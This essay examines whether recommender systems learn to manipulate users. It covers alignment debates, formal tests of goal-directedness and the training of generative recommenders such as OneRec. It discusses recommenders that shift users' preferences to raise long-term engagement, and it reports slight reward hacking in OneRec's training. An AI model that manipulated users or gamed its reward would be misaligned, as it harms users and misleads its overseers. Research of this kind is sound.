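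They can also look for selection outside the model, in an outer loop like the one Krueger and colleagues studied. According to *Ranking by engagement*, companies rank by engagement because experiments show that it brings users back, so they select this type of recommender for its long-term results. But choosing between such broad designs is unlikely to produce a detailed strategy for changing particular users.

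Much of the forum's disagreement was about whether an algorithm could radicalize people "intentionally". One user, SamClarke, thought intention was irrelevant because training keeps whatever works. Reallyeli replied with a test that avoided the word "intentionally", asking whether training would still select a model that shows as much extreme content if that content did not make people more predictable. Reallyeli guessed that it would, because extreme content gets clicks in the short term. Kasirzadeh and Evans use a similar comparison in their definition of exploiting user tampering.

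The answer affects what a company should do. Shortening a recommender's horizon removes its incentive to show extreme posts if it shows them to get more clicks later, but won't help if those posts simply get more clicks today.

Russell identified a real incentive, but neither his argument nor these replies show that typical systems in 2019 had learned to act on it. His claims about political consequences need even more evidence, and the later feed experiments found at most small shifts in political attitudes.

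### Recommenders as practice

In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (May 2019), Vendrov and Nixon argued that effective altruists should put money and careers into improving recommenders. They were less concerned with manipulation than with companies optimizing clicks and time spent, which in their view were only weakly related to what users cared about.

They estimated that people spent about 2.4 billion hours a day on the large services, or 100 million years of human time every year. If better recommendations improved that time by 1 per cent, people would gain a million quality-adjusted life years (a measure of both how long and how well people live) annually.

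Their strongest argument, though, was that the work would help with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do well at practically any task people can do. Recommenders already receive feedback from millions of people and face constant attempts to game them, so researchers could test ideas on them quickly and at a realistic scale. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that solving the problem for recommenders would solve 1 to 10 per cent of it for AGI, and reduce the risk from AI by 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. They took the scale of that risk, 3 billion life years annually, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Multiplying the figures gives 300,000 to 3 million life years, roughly the same as the direct benefit, though Vendrov wrote that he had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything".

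An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender replied that they didn't know what "aligned" meant in practice or how to measure it. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, questioned whether there was a major problem. The post cited four sources, two of them news articles, for its claims of addiction, damaged relationships and radicalization, and Shah found none of the sources convincing. Vendrov agreed that the evidence was weak, and in October 2021 he and Nixon added a correction to the post. They kept their main argument, which didn't depend on those harms.

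Shah and Vendrov also disagreed about whether recommenders resemble the systems that alignment researchers worry about. Shah saw the core of the alignment problem as AI that acts "deliberately and intentionally" and makes plans in new situations. Vendrov answered that a small but growing share of recommenders were trained by reinforcement learning, and that these could carry out complex new sequences of actions towards an objective. Shah asked how he knew. He thought most systems trained by reinforcement learning were better understood as repeating what had worked before, though some of the largest, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, might be exceptions.

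Shah's description fits YouTube's REINFORCE system, which doesn't plan ahead. But a recommender can change people just by repeating what worked before, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's simple learner did with its simulated users. The lack of planning therefore gives more reason to doubt that recommenders are good practice for AGI than to think they are harmless.

### What should replace engagement?

Other researchers asked what recommenders should optimize, mostly setting aside the question of hidden strategies. In September 2020, the Partnership on AI brought together 40 researchers, product managers, journalists and others for a workshop on what recommenders should optimize. According to the Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, the workshop produced the first bibliography of research on recommender alignment.

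*What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) described cases in which companies had modified real recommenders to serve human values. Nixon co-wrote it, as did Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had worked with Russell on the theory of machines that are uncertain about what people want. Jonathan Stray later joined Russell's research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). CHAI's *What’s Right and What’s Wrong with Optimizing for Engagement* (2022) summarized an article by Stray and two colleagues that explained why companies optimize for engagement despite its known harms, and why they would probably continue.

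The group was also more cautious than Russell about what recommenders had done. In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (2023), Stray, Thorburn and Bengani called the evidence for the first three phenomena mixed and noted that almost every paper seemed to define them differently.

In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Stray and Gillian Hadfield described a two-year collaboration with Meta employees on an experimental change that would make Facebook's ranking respond to feedback from users who had agreed to take part. Stray and Luke Thorburn also contributed to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a policy report on designing algorithms that put people first.

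These researchers all treat a recommender as an optimizer with the wrong target, a view that is easier to support than the claim that it has learned to manipulate people. In an audit of Twitter, Milli and colleagues found that the ranking didn't match what users said they wanted. That mismatch is a reason to change the target whether or not the ranking had changed anyone's preferences.

### Did the field neglect recommenders?

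Alignment researchers often used recommenders to introduce the subject of more advanced AI. Russell ends his passage about clicks by asking readers to imagine what "a really intelligent algorithm" could do. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) is mainly about general-purpose AI. Russell warns there that a machine might gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, but he lists this among the open problems for a new kind of AI. Vendrov and Nixon wanted more work on recommenders, but they too thought the strongest argument for it was the benefit to AGI.

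Vendrov and Nixon estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working full time on aligning recommenders with users' values. Their estimate included company employees as well as outside researchers, so it doesn't show how the alignment field divided its time. The alignment field was also small. 80,000 Hours had put spending on AI risk at about $10 million a year in 2017, enough to pay only 100 people $100,000 each.

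Some of the neglect was deliberate. Shah argued that anyone whose main aim was to align AGI should work on whatever helped most with that, which he didn't expect to be recommenders. These priorities are reasonable for someone who thinks that AGI poses the greater danger and that the evidence against recommenders is weak, but they don't justify assuming that recommenders are safe. Shah didn't assume this, and said he was also unconvinced that there *wasn't* a problem.

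Alignment researchers helped write both Krueger and colleagues' paper on hidden incentives and Carroll and colleagues' paper on penalizing preference shifts, which is evidence that they didn't simply neglect recommenders. Anca Dragan, who worked on Carroll's paper and the Twitter audit, had also written with Russell and Hadfield-Menell on machines that learn what people want. Burr and colleagues' paper has 170 citations in Scopus, according to the University of Bristol's record, but the total doesn't show how many came from alignment researchers.

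More recently, some writers on long-term risk worry about "lock-in", in which a harmful ideology or regime becomes stable for a very long time, and suggest that feeds could contribute by showing believers little that challenges them. A feed could have this effect without any strategy for changing people. A February 2026 forum post on the long-term risks of ideological fanaticism links to Vendrov and Nixon's article.

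Alignment researchers noticed the incentive early and produced much of the formal work on it. They did far less to test whether any deployed recommender had learned to act on it. A large part of the difficulty was getting access to those systems and their data. When zdgroff looked for collaborators to test Russell's claim in 2021, he thought the study might find no effect, and that such a result would be interesting only if it came from one of the actual algorithms, using data on its normal scale.

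## By what tests would a recommender count as goal-directed?

A recommender trained on long-term value passes most of the published tests of goal-directedness, at least if its training counts as part of the recommender. A myopic recommender also passes some, but the only goal it can be said to pursue is the next response. No single test is generally accepted. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of AI systems that act with some independence, notes that even the term "AI agent" has no widely accepted definition.

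### Does a goal help to predict it?

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) considered how someone playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. She could trace the machine's electrical states (the physical stance), but that would be far too laborious. She could follow its program and assume that each part does its job (the design stance), but the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to do this. Her best option was to assume that the computer had the goal of winning and work out the most rational move (the intentional stance). This stance is useful when a system is well designed for some goal and the other stances are impractical. The best stance also depends on who is predicting, since a repairman will do better with the physical stance towards the same computer.

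The stance is useful for a recommender if attributing a goal to it lets someone predict choices that a simpler description gets wrong. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender showed right-wing posts to left-wing users early in a session, although these users seldom clicked on them. Someone could have predicted this by assuming that the recommender maximized clicks over the whole session, but not by assuming that it showed people what they would click on.

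Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the idea into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, which maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which optimizes some function, and use Bayes' rule to infer the probability of each description from the system's behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle, because there are usually many ways to interpret the same system as an agent. That is less of a problem for Dennett, who claimed only that the description is useful.

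### How well does the goal predict its choices?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, put a number on Dennett's idea, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They start with a utility function, which gives each outcome a value, such as the total minutes watched. They then compare how well two assumptions predict the system's choices: that it pursues this utility, and that it picks at random. For a single choice among n options, the score is

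MEG = max over β of E[log P(choice | situation) − log(1/n)]

P(choice | situation) = exp(β × U) / Σ exp(β × U)

U is the expected utility of an option in that situation, and the sum in the second line runs over all the options. β measures how reliably the system picks the better option, from 0 for a random choice to infinity for a perfect one. Using the best-fitting β allows an incompetent system to count as pursuing a goal. For a series of choices, the terms are added together.

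In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right. If it heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best-fitting prediction has an average log probability of 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. A random guess has a log probability of log ½, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

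The measure can also separate the two policies in the earlier example of two videos. Video A yields 6 minutes, while B yields 4 but narrows a viewer's taste, so that each later video yields 8. Suppose this is true of half the viewers, and that the others have fixed tastes and never watch B for more than 4 minutes. If the best available videos fill the two later steps, the totals are:

| Viewer | A first | B first |
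|---|---|---|
| Impressionable | 18 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Fixed taste | 18 minutes | 16 minutes |

A myopic policy shows everyone A first. A long-term policy that can tell the viewers apart shows B to the impressionable ones and A to the rest. Their first choices score as follows:

| Policy | MEG for minutes at step 1 | MEG for minutes over three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 0.69 | 0 |
| Long-term | 0 | 0.69 |
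| Long-term, but wrong 20% of the time | 0 | 0.19 |

The myopic policy scores 0 in the last column because the three-step goal predicts its choice for only half the viewers, which is no better than chance. On a real service, the two goals would often favour the same videos, so a myopic ranker would also score above 0 for later engagement. To tell the goals apart, researchers need cases where they conflict.

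The example needs two kinds of viewer because the measure doesn't distinguish maximizing a quantity from minimizing it. If all viewers were impressionable, a policy that always showed A would score 0.69 for the three-step total as well, because it would minimize that total perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues suggest a possible fix, which is to give negative scores to policies that do worse than random.

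They also prove that if a recommendation can affect next week's viewing only by changing the viewer's taste, a policy must be at least as goal-directed towards her taste as towards next week's viewing. A researcher could therefore look for evidence of goal-directedness in her taste tomorrow. On a real service, however, a recommendation also affects what the system learns about the viewer, so the researcher would have to measure that as well.

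The measure has been tried only in a simulated grid of 40 squares. Computing it requires running different policies and observing the outcomes, so a company's existing logs wouldn't be enough. The result also depends on which outcomes researchers consider. Any fixed rule gets a perfect score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes, so the goal has to concern something beyond the recommendations themselves. Even an optimal policy scored lower when MacDermott and colleagues made the goal easier to reach. Similarly, if users would watch for hours whatever an app showed them, long viewing times would be poor evidence that its recommender was optimizing for viewing time.

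### Would it change if its actions had different effects?

A system can also be optimal by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that is the perfect size to block a pipe. The paper defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

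They illustrate this with a mouse on ice, which moves in its chosen direction 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, so choosing right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent. Choosing left gets it the cheese 30 per cent of the time. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it should start choosing left.

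Similar experiments can distinguish a goal from a means to it. Suppose that a simulated recommender changes its choices when researchers alter how videos affect taste. The researchers could then cut the link between taste and viewing, and let the recommender learn that the link is gone. If it stops responding to changes in how videos affect taste, it was influencing taste only to increase viewing.

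The result depends on the variables in the model. If researchers include only recommendations and tastes, leaving out minutes watched, the method will identify taste as the goal. Outsiders who can survey users but can't see a company's engagement data could easily make this mistake.

It also matters whether the system includes the process that made it. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep turning it on when the room is cold. The thermostat alone is therefore not an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat and its design process together do count. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not a policy that has stopped learning.

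### Degrees of agency and histories of learning

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoid a yes-or-no definition. They list four characteristics that make an algorithmic system more agentic, especially in combination:

- underspecification, the degree to which it can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do so
- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions take effect without human intervention
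- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if designed or trained for a particular measurable objective
- long-term planning, the degree to which its design or training links its decisions over time, or makes it predict far ahead

Chan and colleagues were thinking partly of recommenders. They cite the reinforcement learning systems at Meta, YouTube and Spotify, and co-authors Krueger and Carroll had both simulated recommenders that shift users' preferences.

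*The AI Agent Index* adopts the same four characteristics but describes long-term planning more strictly, as reasoning about a problem, constructing a plan and executing it step by step. YouTube's REINFORCE system meets Chan's version because its training credits a choice with later rewards, but it doesn't meet the stricter one because it never constructs a plan.

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin looks instead at how a system came to behave as it does. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory that an agent must have learned to respond selectively to its surroundings. Butlin thinks this is too easy to satisfy, because AlexNet, a program that labels photographs, would count as an agent. He therefore also requires the learning to be sensitive to "instrumental value". The learning must use information about how the system's outputs affect its later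 inputs, and it must serve to increase some kind of feedback over a whole series of interactions.

Reinforcement learning counts as goal-directed, but supervised learning and bandits generally don't, because neither learns to exploit the effects of its outputs on later inputs. Butlin even excludes a supervised model that perfectly copies the choices of a reinforcement learning system. Although instrumental value shaped the examples the model learned from, its own learning was insensitive to that value.

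### Four candidates

The verdict depends on how much of a recommender one includes. A frozen ranker is a trained model that no longer learns.

| Test | Frozen myopic ranker | Same ranker with retraining | Policy trained on long-term value | Whole platform, with engineers and A/B tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett: does a goal help prediction? | A little, for the next response | A little, for the next response | Yes, for later engagement | Yes |
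| MacDermott and colleagues: how much? | High for the next response, lower for later engagement | High for the next response, lower for later engagement | High for later engagement, if training worked | Not practical to measure |
| Kenton and colleagues: would it adapt? | No | Yes, to changes in the next response | Only together with its training | Yes |
| Chan and colleagues: how agentic? | Weak on long-term planning | Weak on long-term planning | Some degree of all four | Outside the scope of the list |
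| Butlin: did it learn from later effects? | No | No | Yes, even if frozen | Probably |

We can predict a frozen myopic ranker's behavior by assuming that its goal is the next click, but knowing that it sorts items by predicted clicks works just as well. If people became bored with clickbait, the ranker would still rate it highly. It has a measurable objective and acts without human intervention, but its training does not link one decision to the next.

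With retraining, the ranker would learn from new logs that people had stopped clicking on clickbait, and would demote it. It therefore adapts to changes in people's immediate responses, but not to what happens afterwards. In the two-video example, it puts A first for a new viewer whether a narrower taste would later lead to 8 minutes of watching per video or none.

Kenton and colleagues discuss a related case that seems to point the other way, the earlier proposal to reward a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts. They conclude that the recommender may still influence people in a goal-directed way if the model learned from past users, because its predictions then reflect how content changed those users. How far this applies to a myopic ranker depends on how far ahead the model predicts clicks. Someone's opinion has little time to change before she clicks on the item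 in front of her, but plenty of time if the model predicts her clicks over the next month.

The ranker's choices affect its later inputs, since people who see more chess may click on more chess. Butlin considers this possibility for AlexNet and argues that it wouldn't be enough, because the learning method still couldn't exploit the effect. His conclusion might change if an outer loop selected among models by their later results, because such selection is sensitive to those effects, as it was in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

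A policy trained on long-term value can pass every test of whether it pursues later engagement, but only within its horizon. If a system counts rewards for no more than 10 hours, changing what a video does to people's tastes a week later would make no difference to its training. The evidence for real systems is also incomplete. SlateQ's long-term ranker on YouTube raised engagement over the myopic one, as we would expect if it pursued that goal, but the published experiment didn't measure whether the ranker's choices changed when the effects of those choices changed.

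Butlin still counts this policy as an agent after it stops learning, because it learned to make its choices for the sake of later rewards. Kenton and colleagues do not. Butlin's account is better for explaining why the policy recommends what it does, while Kenton's is better for predicting what it will do if users change. The disagreement matters less for YouTube's REINFORCE system, because YouTube retrained it continuously with a lag of less than a day.

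Butlin treats Spotify's podcast recommender as a borderline case of agency. It relies on ordinary regression, a form of supervised learning, to estimate return visits to a show over 60 days, and Spotify uses the estimates to increase listening over that period. This is close to Monte Carlo control, a reinforcement learning method that averages the total reward after each action. Butlin accepts that method as sufficient for agency, so the use of supervised learning doesn't by itself rule the recommender out.

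There is direct evidence that whole platforms adapt. When Google found that showing poor ads made people less willing to click on ads, an effect it hadn't allowed for, it changed its policy, factoring that effect into its auction and showing fewer poor ads. *Agency from a causal perspective* includes football teams and governments among goal-directed agents, so counting a company as one isn't unusual. Chan and colleagues' list is meant only for algorithmic systems, and one item on it, "directness of impact", makes little sense when people are part of the system. A platform also pursues several goals, such as revenue, growth and staying within the law, so engagement alone won't predict everything it does.

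### Thermostats and habits

Critics of these tests can point out that a thermostat passes the weakest of them. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* shows how one could say that the thermostat closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would raise the temperature. If goal-directedness requires no more than this, it is unsurprising that a recommender has it.

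Bennett holds that a goal should unify behaviour that otherwise has nothing special in common. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to different things it senses, and a purely physical description is unlikely to show what connects them. A thermostat has one mechanism, so mentioning a goal adds nothing. By this standard, a myopic ranker is close to a thermostat, because it does one kind of sorting. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender meets the standard better, because the three phases of its strategy looked quite different but were connected by their contribution to total clicks.

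This recommender picks the option with the highest estimate of later clicks, so even a sceptic's mechanical description of it mentions the goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) argues more broadly for studying thermostats as if they were agents, even if they lack something that true agents have. This is reasonable for theory, but it means that passing Dennett's test alone is weak evidence of anything that should worry a user.

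The objection about habits is more serious. If YouTube's REINFORCE system only repeats what worked before, as Shah thought most such systems do, it may not represent a long viewing session as a goal.

Butlin doesn't think an agent needs such a representation. Monte Carlo control doesn't represent which situations its actions lead to, but the rewards that followed its past actions shaped its policy and explain what it does now. It makes no difference to the viewer whether a model represents the goal, since a habit of showing video B narrows her taste just as much.

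The difference shows when circumstances change. If narrow tastes stopped bringing more viewing, a recommender that could represent this change and plan accordingly would drop B as soon as it had the information, while one with only a habit would keep choosing B until retraining removed the habit. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes behaviour under usual conditions, and that examining a network's internal workings might be a better way to find goals that persist when conditions change, though they thought such methods were still at an early stage.

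### Goals without minds

None of the tests requires consciousness. Dennett wrote that we can call what we ascribe to the computer beliefs or "belief-analogues" without changing the prediction. Chan and colleagues explicitly exclude consciousness and moral agency from their subject.

The tests don't establish intention in the ordinary sense either. When people accuse someone of intentionally manipulating them, they usually mean that the person foresaw the effect and chose it. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender polarized its simulated users, but it could do so without recognizing the effect as polarization.

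Passing also doesn't show that a recommender can make open-ended plans. Kenton and colleagues contrast their definition with a much more demanding one by the researcher Richard Ngo, which includes self-awareness and planning. Butlin (2023) argues that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead are capable of a further form of agency, which might reasonably be called acting for reasons. YouTube's published systems don't search ahead in this way. A recommender's means are also narrow, since it can only choose which items to show. Dennett called the rationality of a chess computer "pinched and artificial" because it could only play chess.

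### Whose goal is it?

If a company that wants more viewing trains a recommender to increase it, critics of algorithmic power would say that the goal is the company's and the recommender is only its tool. Kenton and colleagues' method can't easily settle this. When they tried it on a model of a person and a robot with exactly the same utility, it wrongly attributed all of the pair's decisions to one agent.

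The goals of a company and its recommender can differ, though. Suppose a new policy raises watch time but drives away advertisers. The company would want to drop it because the company seeks profit. But a training process that rewards only watch time, which the company chose as a stand-in for profit, would keep it.

Chan and colleagues describe this as a principal–agent relationship, in which one party delegates a task to another with different incentives and information. This description fits a policy trained on long-term value quite well. The company chooses the reward and the horizon, and training produces a policy that increases the reward in ways the company may not know about. The description fits X's weighted formula less well, because any long-term goal belongs to the people who set the weights.

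The company remains responsible whether or not its recommender counts as goal-directed. Chan and colleagues compare the company to an employer who is liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. The comparison suggests that a company should be held responsible for strategies it didn't foresee if it chose a reward that encouraged them and didn't check what its recommender had learned.

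## How do generative recommenders choose what to show?

A generative recommender picks an existing item by generating its identifier piece by piece, much as a language model generates a sentence word by word. Meta, YouTube and Kuaishou all run systems they describe as generative, though some replace much more of the older pipeline than others. Kuaishou's OneRec replaces the most, using one model for work that used to pass through several stages. Kuaishou trains OneRec by reinforcement learning, but the published rewards cover only the response to each video, so the model has more control over what people see without having a longer horizon.

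### Turning a video into a code

A service with billions of items has too many for a model to treat each one as a separate word. Rajput, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval*, instead gave each item a short code called a semantic ID. Their system, TIGER, starts with an embedding of the item's description. It finds the closest match in a codebook, a numbered list of 256 reference points, and records its number. It then subtracts that entry from the embedding, matches the remainder against a second codebook, and repeats the process with a third.

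Here is the procedure for a chess lesson. The embedding is invented and has only two numbers, whereas TIGER's have 32.

| Codebook | Still to describe | Closest entry | Number of that entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (5.3, 2.2) | (5, 2) | 7 |
| Second | (0.3, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.3) | 1 |
| Third | (0.1, −0.1) | (0.1, 0) | 4 |

The lesson's code is (7, 1, 4). The first number stands for a broad category and the others narrow it down, so another chess lesson might be (7, 1, 8). If two items have the same code, TIGER adds a fourth number to tell them apart. Three codebooks of 256 entries allow about 16.8 million combinations.

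The three entries in the table add up to (5.3, 2.3), which isn't quite the original embedding, so the coding loses some detail. *From Interests to Semantic IDs* (2026) cites research in which this kind of coding substantially changed which items counted as close neighbours.

To make a recommendation, TIGER writes out the user's history as a sequence of codes. A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, then predicts the next item's code one number at a time:

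P(7, 1, 4 | history) = P(7 | history) × P(1 | history, 7) × P(4 | history, 7, 1)

The systems at YouTube and Kuaishou find the most probable codes by beam search, which keeps several partial codes in play at once. Suppose a viewer likes both chess and cookery, and the search keeps two partial codes at each step:

| Step | Chess | Cookery |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 7: 50% | 12: 30% |
| Second number | 1: 60%, so (7, 1) has 30% | 5: 90%, so (12, 5) has 27% |
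| Third number | 4: 50%, so (7, 1, 4) has 15% | 2: 80%, so (12, 5, 2) has 21.6% |

The cookery video comes first, although picking the most likely number at each step would have led to the chess lesson. The service then looks up the codes and shows the matching videos. It can't show anything for a code that no video has.

Because similar items share parts of their codes, the model can apply what it has learned about older videos to a new one. Rajput and colleagues argue that this makes the model less prone to the feedback loop in which popular items keep getting recommended. TIGER was a small experiment. Its model had about 13 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and its tests used old Amazon reviews of beauty products, sports equipment and toys.

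### Three companies, three designs

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's version, HSTU, which turns a user's record into one long sequence without using short codes. The sequence alternates items with her responses, such as a video, a like, another video and a skip. To rank a new video, the model adds it to the end of the sequence and predicts the response that would follow. X's ranker makes the same kind of prediction, and the service still has to turn the predictions into an order. So HSTU changes how the model processes a history more than it changes the model's purpose.

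*Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes a successor to HSTU that reads 16,000 of a user's past actions and serves billions of people. HSTU's architecture may matter less than the general approach. *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters* (2025) reports that a standard transformer performed similarly to an HSTU model with about 1.5 times as many parameters.

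YouTube's system, PLUM, starts from Gemini, Google's language model. He, Heldt and colleagues (2025) first trained Gemini further on a mixture of viewing histories and video descriptions, so that it learned to connect the codes with words. They then trained it to generate the codes of videos that people had clicked. PLUM only generates candidates, which later stages rank.

OneRec is meant to replace both candidate generation and ranking. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), each video's code is three numbers from codebooks of 8,192 entries, and the model takes in a compressed history of up to 100,000 of a user's past videos. The companies supplied all the figures in this table.

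| System | Parameters | Use | Live result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSTU (Meta) | 1.5 trillion | Several parts of a platform with billions of users | Main metrics up 12.4% |
| PLUM (YouTube) | 4.2 billion, with 900 million active at a time | Candidates for long videos and Shorts | Engaged users up 0.07% for long videos, 0.28% for Shorts |
| OneRec (Kuaishou) | Up to 2.6 billion | About 25% of requests in the main feeds | Time in the app up 0.54%, or 1.24% on Kuaishou Lite |

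The sizes of PLUM and YouTube's earlier generator are hard to compare because their parameters are distributed differently. The neural network accounts for 90 per cent of the parameters in PLUM but accounted for only 0.4 per cent in the earlier generator, where most of the rest were in a huge table of embeddings.

The test added PLUM's nominations to the existing pool, while the control group got the same number of extra nominations from YouTube's best older generator. PLUM spread its recommendations across more videos. The number of different videos that made up 95 per cent of its impressions was 2.6 times the older generator's for long videos and 13 times for Shorts. This supports the claim that semantic IDs help less popular videos.

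More than half of OneRec's headline gain came from replacing stale recommendations with fresh ones. During busy periods, Kuaishou used to show people leftover recommendations from their earlier requests, and OneRec took over that part of the traffic. Any system that computed fresh recommendations instead would probably have shown a gain. Compared with a version of the old pipeline that computed fresh results every time, OneRec increased time spent in the app by 0.20 per cent, or 0.55 per cent on Kuaishou Lite.

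The gain also depended on a second model, a reward model that can pick the best of the generator's 512 candidates. Without that step, OneRec roughly matched the old system on app time (up 0.01 and 0.06 per cent) and got at least 2 per cent fewer likes. Because the reward model scores candidates as a ranker does, OneRec has shortened the pipeline but not quite reduced it to one model.

### What the training rewards

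PLUM and OneRec both begin by imitating logs, and PLUM's final stage of training stays close to imitation. He and colleagues call it supervised fine-tuning. They multiply the log-probability of each clicked video's code by a "handcrafted reward signal", which moves the model in the direction

r × ∇ log P(code | history)

This is almost the same expression as in YouTube's REINFORCE system, although in practice He and colleagues save computing time by selecting clicks according to r and then weighting them equally. The two systems differ in what they count as reward. Chen and colleagues added up several hours of later activity, while He and colleagues don't publish what goes into r. If r included the next day's viewing, PLUM would learn to favour videos for their later effects without any step called reinforcement learning.

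Kuaishou's OneRec team added reinforcement learning because a model that only imitates logs tends to reproduce the old system's choices. At first the reward was a "P-Score", a single number that a neural network calculates for each user and video. The network is trained on responses such as clicks, likes and long views. Engineers still set how much each kind of response counts in training, but the network can combine them differently for different people.

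For a random 1 per cent of users in the training data, OneRec generates 512 videos and the reward model scores them all. Each video's score is then compared with the rest of the group:

advantage = (P-Score − group average) / group standard deviation

If there were only four videos, scoring 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, their advantages would be about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the codes with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. The method, ECPO, is a variant of GRPO, which developers use to train language models, with extra limits on how strongly a bad score can change the model.

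This calculation does not include what the user does after the video. The model chooses the code's three numbers in sequence, but together they make a single recommendation. OneRec's training is therefore much closer to a contextual bandit than to SlateQ.

The user doesn't see most of the 512 videos. OneRec's reward comes from a model's prediction of how she would respond, as in the earlier proposal to reward predicted engagement. Kenton and colleagues' worry about long-range predictions hardly applies here, because the responses the OneRec team lists are immediate.

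Adding this training to the imitation stage raised time in the app by 0.26 per cent, and by 0.22 per cent on Kuaishou Lite. But more than half of the generated codes stopped matching any video, because lowering the probability of bad choices unintentionally lowered that of many valid codes too. A separate reward for valid codes raised the matching share to 95 per cent.

The model also learned to exploit its reward slightly. In one experiment, the team used predicted views as the reward and trained OneRec on its own latest candidates instead of those of a fixed older model. The predicted view rate rose by 5.6 per cent, but the gain in app time over the old pipeline rose only from 1.51 to 1.56 per cent. The team attributes this to "slight reward hacking", meaning that the model raised the score without much improving what the score was supposed to measure.

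Other versions of the method differ in detail. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes OneRec as generating a whole list at a time and learning from preferences that a reward model supplies. In *OneMall*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use Kuaishou's ranking model to reward a generator in the company's shopping service, which they say serves over 400 million people a day.

### Learning from its own recommendations

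The second version of OneRec learns from what people actually watch. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes models of up to 8 billion parameters, of which Kuaishou deployed one with 1 billion. The new reward compares how long a user watched a video with how long she watched earlier videos of similar length. If she watches 40 seconds of a one-minute clip, and she watched 17 of 20 earlier clips of similar length for 40 seconds or less, the clip scores 17/20, or 0.85.

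Videos in the top quarter of each training batch count as +1, videos that people marked as disliked count as −1, and the rest count as 0. Long videos don't score higher just because they are long. Watch time is also compared with each person's own habits, which limits what the system could gain by making someone watch everything for longer, since her new habits would soon become the standard for later videos.

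By this time OneRec was serving a quarter of the traffic, so the team could test whether learning from its own recommendations helped. These are the results for the main app, compared with the first OneRec:

| | Trained on the old pipeline's recommendations | OneRec's own recommendations included |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.165% | +0.227% |
| Videos viewed | −0.90% | +0.72% |
| Comments | −4.98% | +6.39% |

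The simplest explanation is that the data a new system collects correct its estimates of choices the older system rarely made. Facebook's engineers gave this explanation for their notification model.

The remaining data from the old pipeline are biased toward videos it showed often. YouTube corrected for this kind of bias with importance weights, but the OneRec team couldn't calculate the old pipeline's probabilities. They used the current model's own instead, which makes every weight equal to 1, so those videos still have more influence on training.

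The team did correct a different problem, with dislikes, by using a new method called GBPO. In the ordinary method, updates grow as the model's probability of generating the video shrinks. If someone dislikes a video that OneRec had only a 1 per cent chance of generating, the ordinary method multiplies the update by 100, although there is hardly any probability left to remove. GBPO keeps the multiplier close to 1 here.

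Overall, the second version raised time in the app by 0.467 per cent over the first, and by 0.741 per cent on Kuaishou Lite.

### More control over the same short horizon

YouTube's older candidate generator and ranker had different objectives, so they partly worked against each other. The OneRec team describes the same problem in Kuaishou's old pipeline, where hundreds of goals were introduced at different points. In OneRec, the P-Score used to train the generator can also be used to pick the final videos, so the reward affects what viewers see much more directly.

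This should make OneRec easier to predict from its goal than the pipeline was, and MacDermott and colleagues measure this kind of predictability. There is also some direct evidence, because the choices shifted with the reward when the team compared rewards for the second version. The learned score raised comments by 15.5 per cent and app time by 0.27 per cent, while the reward based on viewing time and dislikes raised comments by 0.9 per cent and app time by 0.30 per cent.

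Another case comes close to Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system adapts. OneRec tended to show more clips from content farms, which repackage other people's videos. The team lowered the reward for these clips whenever their share passed a set limit. Exposure of the clips fell by 9.59 per cent, while time spent in the app held steady.

But the goal in all these cases is a good response to the current video. In the earlier two-video example, OneRec would still choose video A over video B, which narrows the viewer's taste. Butlin's test would probably exclude OneRec for the same reason it excludes other bandits. OneRec-V2 does learn from people its earlier recommendations may have changed, but a video gets no credit for making the next one more appealing.

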